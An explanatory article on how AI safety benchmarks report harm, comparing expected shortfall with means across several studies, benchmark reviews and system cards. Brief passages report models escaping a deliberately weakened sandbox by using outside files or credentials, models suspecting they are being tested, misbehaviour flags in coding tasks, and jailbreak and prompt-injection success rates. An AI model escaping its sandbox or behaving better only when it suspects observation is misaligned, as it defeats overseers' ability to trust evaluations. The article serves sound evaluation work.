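*SHARP* covers 11 models from 2024 and 2025, which each answered 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects, once per prompt. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) judged every answer without being told which model wrote it. They assessed four dimensions of harm: bias, unfair treatment of groups, ethical problems and epistemic unreliability (false or poorly supported claims). Each judge's ratings give a number from 0 to 1 for each dimension.

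A formula then combines the judges in a way that leans towards the harshest. If they give 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the result is about 0.50, whereas the plain average would be 0.30. Next, the four dimensions $h_1, \dots, h_4$ become one harm score,

$$H = 1 - (1-h_1)(1-h_2)(1-h_3)(1-h_4) ,$$

which would be the chance of at least one harm if the four numbers were independent probabilities. *SHARP* does not claim that they are. An answer that scores 0.5 on all four dimensions gets 0.94, so bad answers bunch up just below 1. To spread them out, the last step takes a logarithm:

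$$L = -\ln(1-H) .$$

This *log-risk* is 0 for a harmless answer, 2.3 when $H$ is 0.9, 4.6 when it is 0.99 and 6.9 when it is 0.999. The main statistic is the ES of log-risk at a tail level of 5%.

| Model | Mean log-risk | ES at 5% | 95% interval for ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 | 1.31–2.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 | 3.30–4.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 | 3.15–3.83 |
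| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 3.87 | 3.48–4.27 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.59 | 3.90 | 3.34–4.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 | 4.07–4.94 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.21 | 5.29 | 4.95–5.61 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 | 5.11–6.49 |
| Mistral Large | 1.32 | 5.99 | 5.28–6.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.97 | 7.93 | 6.65–9.33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 | 6.89–10.17 |

### One reversal among 55 pairs

In *SHARP*'s table, the eleven models rank almost the same by the tail measure as by the mean. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro swap places, and the other nine keep the same rank. The rank correlation is 0.99. The table therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that worst-case harm is "largely invisible" to evaluations based on the mean.

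Even that one reversal could be due to chance. The paper lists intervals for the differences between six pairs of models, but not for this pair. For the listed pairs, the interval is about as wide as it would be if the two models had answered unrelated prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro differ in ES by 0.28, and if the same holds for them, the interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.9. Their means differ by only 0.014, which is also well within sampling error.

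The abstract makes a more specific claim, that models with similar average risk can show "more than twofold differences in tail exposure and volatility". No pair in the table supports the claim about tail exposure. Six pairs have means within 10% of each other, and the largest difference in ES among them is 13%. Among pairs whose ES differs by more than a factor of two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the closest means, and one mean is 2.85 times the other. The paper defines volatility but gives no table of it, so readers can't check that part of the claim.

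The models gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat rank seventh and eighth on both the mean (1.21 and 1.30) and ES (5.29 and 5.73). Their order is therefore the same on both measures, although an appendix describes the pair as a "concrete decision flip". The interval for the difference in ES runs from −0.23 to 1.25, which includes zero, so it isn't clear whether the models differ in ES.

ES separates the models more widely than the mean in absolute terms, with values spanning 6.7 units compared with 2.0. In relative terms the mean separates them more, with a factor of about 14 between the best and worst models, compared with 5 for ES. ES is also slightly worse at separating models relative to sampling error, since the 95% intervals overlap for 14 of the 55 pairs under ES and 11 under the mean. The paper's own test of differences in ES separates 44 pairs. The paper recommends sorting models into tiers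 instead of ranking them one by one, which is sensible for either measure.

The ratios differ because the worst models are bad on ordinary prompts too. The worst 5% of prompts account for more than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's total log-risk but only about a fifth of Llama 3.1 405B's. The models in this test differ most, in relative terms, on the other 95% of prompts, where Llama's average is about 24 times Claude's.

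### The scale and the judges matter as much

A mean of log-risk is more sensitive to terrible answers than a mean of $H$, so it partly serves the purpose of a tail measure. This is because a rise in $H$ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to log-risk as a rise from 0 to 0.9. Without the logarithm, ES at 5% lies between 0.96 and 1.00 for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it hardly distinguishes the others.

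Changing the scale reorders as many models as changing the measure does. Averaging $H$ instead of log-risk swaps DeepSeek-Chat and Mistral Large, and taking the ES of $H$ swaps Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Moving the tail level from 5% to 10%, or to 2.5%, also reverses one pair.

Replacing the judges would probably matter more. Two of the three judges are also among the tested models, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, has the best result. When the researchers dropped GPT-5.1 from the panel, the ranking by ES stayed the same. When they dropped either Claude or Gemini, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) fell to 0.89, which means that three pairs among the 11 models switched order. The researchers don't identify those pairs. The formula that combines the judges' scores follows the harshest judge, so a single lenient judge can't lower a score very far, and Claude's lead is large. Still,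 the proper check would be a panel with no tested models, which the researchers leave to later work.

Tail measures can also reverse the order of harms within a model. Epistemic unreliability has a higher mean score than bias in all 11 models, but bias has the higher ES in nine of them. For those nine, a developer who set priorities by ES instead of the mean would work on bias before factual reliability. This result depends partly on how the researchers built the scores. They multiply the bias score by up to 1.5 when the bias is explicit or affects people who belong to several groups at once, but use no such multiplier for the other three dimensions. *SHARP* warns against treating comparisons between dimensions as rankings of how serious the harms are.

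### The worst version of each request

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) reports average and worst-case scores side by side for 18 more recent models. Its 1,188 test items come from 19 public safety benchmarks and cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, manipulation of the public and loss of human control over AI. Each model was given every item in several altered forms. Some paraphrased the request, changed its tone or framed it differently. Another asked the model to reconsider its first answer, and the last placed the request in an invented workplace, with documents and pressure to finish the task.

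Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer. The worst-case score is the average of each item's lowest score across these versions. It therefore measures safety under the worst wording of a typical request, whereas ES over prompts would measure safety on the worst requests.

| Model | Average | Worst case | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9 | 73.2 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |
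| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 | 22.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.3 | 49.3 | 23.0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.8 | 16.2 | 28.6 |

Every model's score falls by 15 to 37 points. Some fall is inevitable because the lowest of several scores can't exceed their average, so only the differences between models' falls are informative. The gap between the best and worst models widens from 45 points to 57, but the ratio of their shortfalls from a perfect score shrinks from 5.5 to 3.1. In the social-harm results, absolute gaps also widen and ratios shrink.

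Five of the 153 pairs of models change order when a tail measure replaces the average. Three of these are pairs of neighbouring models that were at most 2.3 points apart on the average and are at most 1.3 points apart in the opposite order on the tail measure. Emmerson and colleagues give no error bars, but sampling error alone could explain differences that small, since the standard error of an average over 1,188 independent items can be as large as 1.5 points.

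The other two reversals are too large for that. Llama 3.1 8B has about the same average as Gemma and Qwen, but its worst case is about 14 points lower. Its average is almost the same for the reworded requests (72.6) as for the workplace scenarios (72.3), so the problem isn't visible in either average alone.

As with rank changes under repeated sampling, the explanation is that Llama's failures are evidently spread over more requests than Gemma's. A user who rephrases a refused request would succeed more often with Llama.

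Judge errors and rewritings that make a request more harmful both add up over several versions, as judge errors do over repeated answers. A human rater found that 83% of 96 sampled rewritings tested the same harm as the original, but only 67% of those about manipulation did. Flawed rewritings probably lower every model's worst-case score, so they explain the general fall more easily than they explain Llama's extra 14 points.

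### When a defence lowers the failure rate and worsens the tail

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, and it can weaken the model's safeguards. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) propose a way to limit this damage. They prove that limiting the average damage doesn't limit how many prompts the model gets much worse on. So they require that the model get worse by more than a set amount $\tau$ on at most a share $\alpha$ of the safety examples.

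Training by gradual adjustment needs a smooth constraint, and a count of violations jumps. They replace the count with a ramp. If $z$ is the damage on one example, their constraint is

$$E\big[\max(0,\ 1+\beta(z-\tau))\big] \le \alpha ,$$

where $\beta$ sets the steepness. The replacement is stricter than a limit on the count. With $c = \tau - 1/\beta$, it says that the average excess of $z$ over $c$ is at most $\alpha/\beta$. Putting this into the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives

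$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha(z) \le c + \frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\beta} = \tau .$$

The method therefore limits expected shortfall (ES) as well as the number of violations. With the settings in the main experiments, the ES of the damage at a tail level of 5% may not exceed 0.1. This limit applies to the probability the model assigns to a fixed set of safe answers, and doesn't directly restrict the harm in the answers the model generates.

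To measure harm in those answers, Entesari and Fazlyab gave each model 700 new harmful prompts and used a classifier that gives a probability for each category of harm. They recorded the highest probability for each prompt, counted the prompt as a failure if that probability was above 0.4, and also reported percentiles. The 90th percentile is the value at risk at a tail level of 10%.

The comparison of defences for Qwen-3.5-9B shows the clearest reversal in these papers. The researchers fine-tuned the model on a news-sorting task in which half the training examples were harmful.

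| Defence | Failure rate | 90th percentile of harm probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 0.885 |
| Booster | 62.2% | 0.845 |
| Vaccine | 62.2% | 0.938 |

Vaccine and Booster both change the safety training before fine-tuning so that later harmful examples do less damage. They tie on failure rate, and both do better than no defence, but Vaccine's 90th percentile is worse than with no defence. It differs from Booster's by 0.093, far more than the roughly 0.007 by which it varied across three runs with different random seeds. On a second task, sorting film reviews by sentiment, Vaccine again had a lower failure rate but a higher 90th percentile than no defence.

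Safety training alone produced a similar pattern in the smaller Qwen-3.5-4B. It cut the failure rate from 43% to 35%, but the 90th percentile rose from 0.707 to 0.738 and the 99th from 0.938 to 0.961. These are single runs, and the rise at the 90th percentile is no larger than some of the variation between repetitions elsewhere in the paper. In the other two models, the same training worsened both the failure rate and the tail percentiles, so the measures agreed on the direction of change.

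Most of the remaining comparisons are similar to those in the social-harm table. Two of the 36 pairs of defences tested on Qwen-3.5-4B with film reviews reverse order, and in both pairs the defences differ by less than the variation between repetitions. For Llama 3.1 8B, Entesari and Fazlyab report the median instead of the 90th percentile, because the higher percentiles were close to 1 for every defence.

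These percentiles measure the classifier's confidence that an answer is harmful, not how severe the harm is. An answer that is certainly a mild insult could score higher than one that is probably a bomb recipe. Vaccine's result shows that more of its answers are unmistakably harmful, but someone would have to read them to find out whether they are also more dangerous.

### Comparing whole distributions

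The percentile curves for Qwen-3.5-4B before and after safety training cross, so neither version stochastically dominates the other, meaning that neither is at least as good at every threshold. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues built a ranking method for such cases in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2024, first posted in 2023).

For each pair of models, the method plots each model's tail average at every tail level and calculates how much of the squared distance between the two curves lies where the first model is behind. The result is 0 if the first model dominates and 1 if the second does. Averaging this number over all opponents determines each model's rank. The method also tests whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.

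They applied the method to 12 models' responses to 5,000 written instructions, combining eight automatic measures of quality into one score. Flan-T5, an early Google model, ranked sixth by mean win rate, which leaderboards commonly used at the time, but close to last by every other method. A win rate measures how often one model's answer beats another's, but not by how much. For the invented models, a random answer from A beats one from B 49% of the time, even though only A ever fails.

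This large change of rank came from replacing a win rate, not a mean score. The scores also measured how well models followed instructions, so Flan-T5's bad tail consisted of poor answers, not harmful ones. Nitsure and colleagues support their ranking by showing that it agrees with one based on ChatGPT's ratings, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they used second-order dominance to produce both rankings.

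Their second test did concern harm. Five models, including three sizes of Llama 2, each completed about 20,000 prompts ten times, and a classifier rated the toxicity. First-order dominance, which compares failure rates at every threshold, and second-order dominance, which compares tail averages, ranked the models in the same order. Changing what the classifier read had more effect than changing the type of dominance. Falcon 40B rose from fourth place to second when the classifier rated the prompt and the completion together.

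The models in that study are now only of historical interest. The three 2026 papers on social harm, systemic risk and fine-tuning don't cite the study, and they summarise the tail with averages, minimums or percentiles instead of testing for dominance.

### When to expect a reversal

ES can't reverse a ranking by failure rate when each prompt has one pass-or-fail result. It can when scores are graded or when several answers to the same request are grouped. Llama 3.1 8B fell behind Gemma when answers were grouped this way.

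The models' distributions must also differ in shape, by an amount that depends on how close their means are. Let $m$ be a model's mean loss and let $r = \mathrm{ES}/m$ measure how concentrated its losses are in the tail. If Model 1 has the lower mean, it has the higher ES only when

$$\frac{r_1}{r_2} > \frac{m_2}{m_1} .$$

The invented models A and B have equal means but concentrations of 3.6 and 2.0, so ES clearly separates them. In the social-harm results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's concentration is 11% higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro's and their means differ by only 3%, so ranking by ES instead of the mean reverses their order. Claude's concentration is 22% higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but their means differ by 25%, so their order stays the same.

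Concentration ranges from 3.9 to 10.7 across those 11 models. It is highest for the models with the lowest means, but the differences in concentration are too small to outweigh the large differences in mean. This pattern may be common, because a model that rarely misbehaves has most of its harm in a few answers, and a model that often misbehaves also tends to have worse extremes.

A real reversal can still be too small to detect. ES differs by about 8% between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and an evaluator would need nearly 8,000 prompts, instead of 901, for an 80% chance of confirming a difference of that size. Tail measures also require a scale that can distinguish between very harmful answers. If every model's worst answers score 0.99, as the fine-tuned Llama's nearly did, the tail figures will be almost equal whatever the answers contain.

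Tail measures will therefore seldom change the choice between models whose average harm differs by a factor of two. They are more likely to affect the choice when a developer compares versions of one model, or several defences with similar failure rates, as Vaccine and Booster had.

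## What do benchmarks report now, and what should a report contain?

Expected shortfall (ES) and mean shortfall need graded scores, and most safety benchmarks don't publish any. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) use the share of answers that pass or fail as their main or only result.

Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish levels of severity. For 14 of those, the designers justify the levels by citing earlier research, an industry standard or a company's usage policy. The other 22 rely on the designers' own judgement or on a language model's labels, or come with no explanation. Yu and colleagues want designers to state whether the levels are evenly spaced, whether each level is a multiple of the one below, or whether the top level marks a catastrophe. They recommend the severity scales used in trauma medicine and cybersecurity as examples.

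Benchmark designers give uncertainty more attention. They acknowledge it for 198 benchmarks (94%), typically in a disclaimer. When they act on it, they mostly address uncertainty from the judge, for example by having several judges vote. Some give 95% confidence intervals, but few repeat the whole test or vary the wording of prompts.

Navaie found a similar pattern in a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, which he coded alone. Nine discussed limitations or remaining risks, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. Ten papers are too few for reliable percentages. The four with worst-case results were also all about attacks or robustness, so such results were their subject.

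AIR-Bench 2024, which Yu and colleagues use as a case study, takes its risk categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. A language model gives each answer 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for an ambiguous response and 0 for harmful compliance. The main published figure is the refusal rate, the share of answers that score 1, so it doesn't distinguish ambiguous responses from harmful compliance.

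Yu and colleagues praise the benchmark's coverage and its check of the judge against people, which gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They object that the refusal rates, such as one of 89%, have no confidence intervals. A refusal rate of 89% also doesn't show how many of the other 11% of answers were ambiguous and how many were harmful. The mean score would be 0.945 if all of them were ambiguous and 0.89 if all were harmful. Publishing the two shares separately would provide this information without further testing.

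The benchmark does rank severity in another way, by matching its risk categories to the tiers of the EU's AI Act. But a tier describes only the subject of a request, so a vague answer and a detailed one on the same forbidden subject belong to the same tier.

### What a grade leaves out

AILuminate turns the percentage of violating answers into a grade. A model with no violations in 12,000 answers gets the same top grade as one with 12, although the upper bound on the second model's failure rate is more than six times as high. If all 12 violations concerned one hazard, the model would fail on 1.2% of that hazard's 1,000 prompts and still meet the overall limit for the top grade. Buyers therefore need the count for each hazard as well as the overall grade.

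McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, examined more generally how benchmarks can mislead their users. They read the documentation of 26 popular benchmarks and listed 57 ways a user could reach a wrong or unsupported conclusion, along with 196 countermeasures. Their scoring system, BenchRisk, gives each problem a severity from 0 to 1 and an initial likelihood of 1. A benchmark's points for a problem equal the amount by which its countermeasures reduce severity times likelihood. For example, one problem, with a severity of 0.8, is that developers can run a test as often as they like. AILuminate restricts such runs, which cuts the likelihood by 70%, so it earns $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$ points.

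The benchmarks scored lowest on longevity, which means how long a benchmark stays reliable after release. On a scale from 0 to 100, 24 of the 26 scored 28 or less. Most come from academic researchers, who are encouraged to publish their data, and developers can then train on the test questions. Another common problem is defining a task too broadly for the prompts to cover, and 16 benchmarks had no countermeasure for it.

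AILuminate had the highest average score, 74, and AIR-Bench averaged 34. McGregor and colleagues disclose that at least one person worked on both AILuminate and BenchRisk, so the top score deserves some caution. They also publish each benchmark's lowest score across the five dimensions they assess, which is useful because an average can hide a low score here too. For example, WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, has the third-highest average (51) but scores only 4 for longevity.

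These scores are expert judgements based on public documents. When five of the paper's authors independently assessed the same benchmark, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 countermeasures. They didn't observe users making decisions, so BenchRisk shows how a benchmark could mislead someone but not how often it does.

### What can be recovered from a system card

AI developers usually publish their own safety results in system cards. Some of these results contain more information than they appear to. Anthropic reported a harmless response rate of 98.76%, give or take 0.29 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025. If that margin is an ordinary 95% interval for independent answers, the number of answers must have been about

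$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.9876 \times 0.0124}{0.0029^2} \approx 5{,}600 ,$$

of which about 70 were harmful. If the margin is a single standard error, the number of answers was only about 1,450. Readers shouldn't have to guess. No calculation can recover how severe the 70 answers were, or whether they came from 70 different prompts or from repeated answers to a few.

The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 compares the model with Claude Opus 5 in words. The harmless response rate on single requests was "slightly lower" than that of Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, the new model did better on biological weapons but worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. Results on election integrity were slightly lower but within the margin of error. The breakdown by subject helps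 readers who care more about weapons than about drugs, but they can't calculate a failure rate or an interval from "slightly lower".

A verbal rating can also combine the level of risk with uncertainty about that level. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic changed its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It explained that the change reflected greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Without that explanation, a reader would probably have assumed that the models had become more dangerous.

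Changes to a test make figures harder to compare. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a harmless response rate of 97.84%, 1.4 percentage points below that of Claude Opus 4.6. The share of harmful answers was therefore nearly three times as high. But the test also had a new category for illegal and controlled substances. If the older model's figure came from the earlier categories, the change in the test could explain part of the difference. Comparing the models only on the categories common to both versions would avoid this problem.

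OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses several measures. For a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), it gives refusal rates with 95% confidence intervals. For attackers who adapt over several turns, it gives a worst-case success rate, which is the share of requests for which the model withstands all $n$ attempts. One minus this rate is the share for which at least one attempt succeeds, so the rate directly measures resistance to persistent misuse.

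OpenAI also reports that resistance to indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, rose from 96.23% for its predecessor to 99.79%. The attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about 18-fold. The precision of that estimate depends on the number of queries tested. Two successful attacks in 950 queries and 21 in 10,000 both give 0.21%, but the exact 95% confidence intervals are 0.03% to 0.76% and 0.13% to 0.32%. The rate is also an average per query. If each query succeeded independently at that rate, an attacker who made 100 of them would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once.

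Comparisons with older models need particular care, because a test exaggerates progress if its prompts were written to defeat those models. In a post about preparing Astra for release, OpenAI says that the model refuses 91.5% of requests on its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, attackers wrote the fixed jailbreak prompts to defeat past GPT models, so lower scores for those models are expected. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 2% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. On a test containing only prompts that defeated the old model, the old model would score 0% and the new one 98%.

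OpenAI generated half the prompts with an attacker it had not used for training, to test whether the improvement carried over to new attacks. Using a new attacker doesn't remove the bias against older models if it was also aimed at them.

In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The counts matter here too, because a fall from 2,000 flags to 1,000 would be strong evidence of improvement, but a fall from 20 to 10 could be chance.

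A more recent result includes the number of scenarios tested. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment the model is not supposed to leave. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.1 in 21%. Assuming about 1,800 independent scenarios, the exact interval for Mythos 5.2 runs from about 2.4% to 4.0%. Mythos 5.2 is therefore practically tied with Opus 5.5, and both are clearly better than Mythos 5.1.

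But Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, also voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the mean, the failure rate and ES will all be too favourable. Evaluators should report how often the model voiced such suspicion and give failure rates with and without the trials where it did, though this would still miss suspicions the model didn't express.

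### A minimal report

Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, proposes a minimum reporting standard for language models used in software engineering. It requires an average or success rate, a measure of spread, a confidence interval, the number of runs, the stopping rule, the model version and settings, and the exact prompts. Most of this applies equally to safety tests, but the standard does not require a measure of the worst outcomes, and percentiles are optional.

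The recommended stopping rule is also risky when failures are rare. Ortin advises repeating a test until the confidence interval is narrower than a chosen width, one percentage point in the worked example. If a model gives no harmful answers, the interval recommended for pass-or-fail results becomes that narrow after 381 answers. A model that fails once in 1,000 answers on average has a 68% chance of giving 381 answers without a failure. Safety evaluators should instead choose in advance a number of answers large enough to support their claim, or continue until they have seen a set number of failures.

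A minimal safety report can be short. Suppose the 1,000 answers from each invented model are a sample. The evaluator drew 1,000 different harmful requests at random from one source, asked each once, and fixed the threshold at 0.5 in a dated plan before testing. People then read every answer the judge had flagged and 200 of the others, and found no mistakes in its decisions.

| Result | Model A | Model B | Model C |
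|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 20 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 | 80 of 1,000 |
| Failure rate | 2.0% | 0% | 8.0% |
| Exact 95% interval or bound | 1.2% to 3.1% | below 0.30% (one-sided) | 6.4% to 9.9% |
| Severity among failures | 0.40 for all 20 | none observed | 0.10 for all 80 |
| Mean shortfall | 0.008 | 0 | 0.008 |
| Upper limit on mean shortfall | 0.015 | 0.0015 | 0.049 |
| ES at 5% | 0.42 | 0.228 | 0.60 |
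| ES at 1% | 0.90 | 0.228 | 0.60 |

The unit of count here is one answer to one prompt, and the report has to state it because an interval can describe different kinds of repetition. In the worked example in *SafeLLM4SE*, Ortin ran a small Gemini model 30 times on the same 164 programming problems. The model solved 93.35% on average, with an interval from 92.94% to 93.76%. That interval covers repeated runs on those problems. For new problems of the same kind, the margin could be as large as 3.8 percentage points either way, because 164 is a small sample.

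A report should include the date when the evaluator fixed the threshold, so that readers can confirm that nobody chose it after seeing the scores. This matters for A and C because the threshold affects which of them has the lower mean shortfall.

Reporting failures as a count out of the number of trials lets readers calculate their own intervals and combine results from several tests. For Model B, the bound of 0.30% is much more informative than the observed rate of zero. Yu and colleagues recommend calling such results "observed frequencies", because "probability" suggests that the figure also applies outside the test.

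The report should include severity because mean shortfall alone can't distinguish model A from model C. When severities vary, the report should give the number of failures at each level and describe the worst failures. The upper limits on mean shortfall aren't useful for ranking models, since C's limit is higher only because C failed more often.

The report gives ES at two tail levels because how Models A and C rank depends on the level. ES at 1% is the average of only ten answers. None of Model B's answers scored below 0.772, but up to 0.30% of its possible answers could score lower. If those answers had the maximum loss, B's ES at 1% would be 0.46, twice the observed value. If the judge records only pass or fail, the report should leave ES out. If the judge's levels only rank answers, the report should replace both mean shortfall and ES with the share of answers at each level.

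Judge errors can matter more than sampling error. The 200 unflagged answers that people read support only the claim that fewer than 1.5% of Model B's answers are harmful. The tighter upper limit of 0.30% depends on the judge having classified the other 800 correctly. A report should therefore state how many answers people checked, and give missed harms and false alarms separately, because a single agreement figure such as a kappa of 0.86 doesn't distinguish them.

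Finally, readers need to know where the prompts came from. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a benchmark's failure rate by how common such prompts are in real use. Model A's 2% failure rate would mean about two failures per 100,000 requests if one user request in 1,000 resembles the test prompts, and about 20 if one in 100 does.

They also describe benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in deployment. That is reasonable when attackers will send harder prompts than the test contains, but not in general. OpenAI built one of its main test sets from real conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. It also ran those tests without the filters that protect the public service. A report should state which safeguards were on, because the same model can have very different failure rates with and without them.

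### Selective quotation, gaming and single scores

Publishing more measures gives developers more results to choose from when they advertise a model. Model A has a lower failure rate and a lower ES at 5% than Model C, but C has a lower average severity and a lower ES at 1%. Each developer could accurately advertise the two measures on which its model does better.

Pre-registration makes this kind of selection visible. Before testing, the evaluator publishes a dated plan that specifies the main measure, the threshold, the tail levels and the number of answers. If the plan specifies ES at 1%, A's developer can still advertise the 5% figure, but readers can see the switch. Navaie would also require researchers to report failures and null results alongside successes. Pre-registration gives little protection if a developer can run the test privately before registering a plan, so an outside body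 should hold the prompts or keep a record of every run. A single score doesn't prevent selective quotation either, because a developer can choose which benchmark to quote.

The risk that developers will optimise for a published tail measure is harder to dismiss. Suppose Model A's developer knew the prompts and trained the model to give harmless answers to the 20 it had failed. The mean score would rise only from 0.884 to 0.90, but ES at 5% would fall from 0.42 to 0.10 and the failure rate would drop to zero. The model might be no safer on any other prompt. This kind of patching therefore improves tail measures much more than it improves the mean.

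Evaluators can reduce the problem by keeping prompts confidential and replacing them regularly. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes, and McGregor and colleagues accept that making a benchmark more reliable for decisions may make it less useful for science.

Releasing the raw scores is a partial solution. The evaluator can publish a file with one row per answer, containing the score, the hazard category, the judge's version and a label for groups of related prompts, but not the prompts or answers. Readers can then calculate a failure rate at any threshold or ES at any tail level, and can more easily expose selective quotation. They still can't check the judge without the answers, so an independent reviewer needs access to them. Navaie asks researchers who withhold material to list what they are withholding and why, explain how others can get access, and state when they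 will reconsider.

The best argument for a single score is that people can act on it. Someone buying a model for a school may not know what expected shortfall is, and McGregor and colleagues argue that a benchmark is unreliable for any user who doesn't understand it. Of the 26 benchmarks they assessed, only AILuminate earned points for studying how prospective users read its results. A fuller report could plausibly lead to better decisions than a grade, but their assessment doesn't test this. Researchers could test it by showing two groups of buyers the same results, one as a grade and the other as a full report.

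Evaluators can also put a simple verdict at the top of a detailed report, as long as they set the rule in advance. For example, a model might pass if the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate is below 0.5% and none of its observed answers scores below 0.2. Model B would pass, Model C would fail the first condition, and Model A would fail both.
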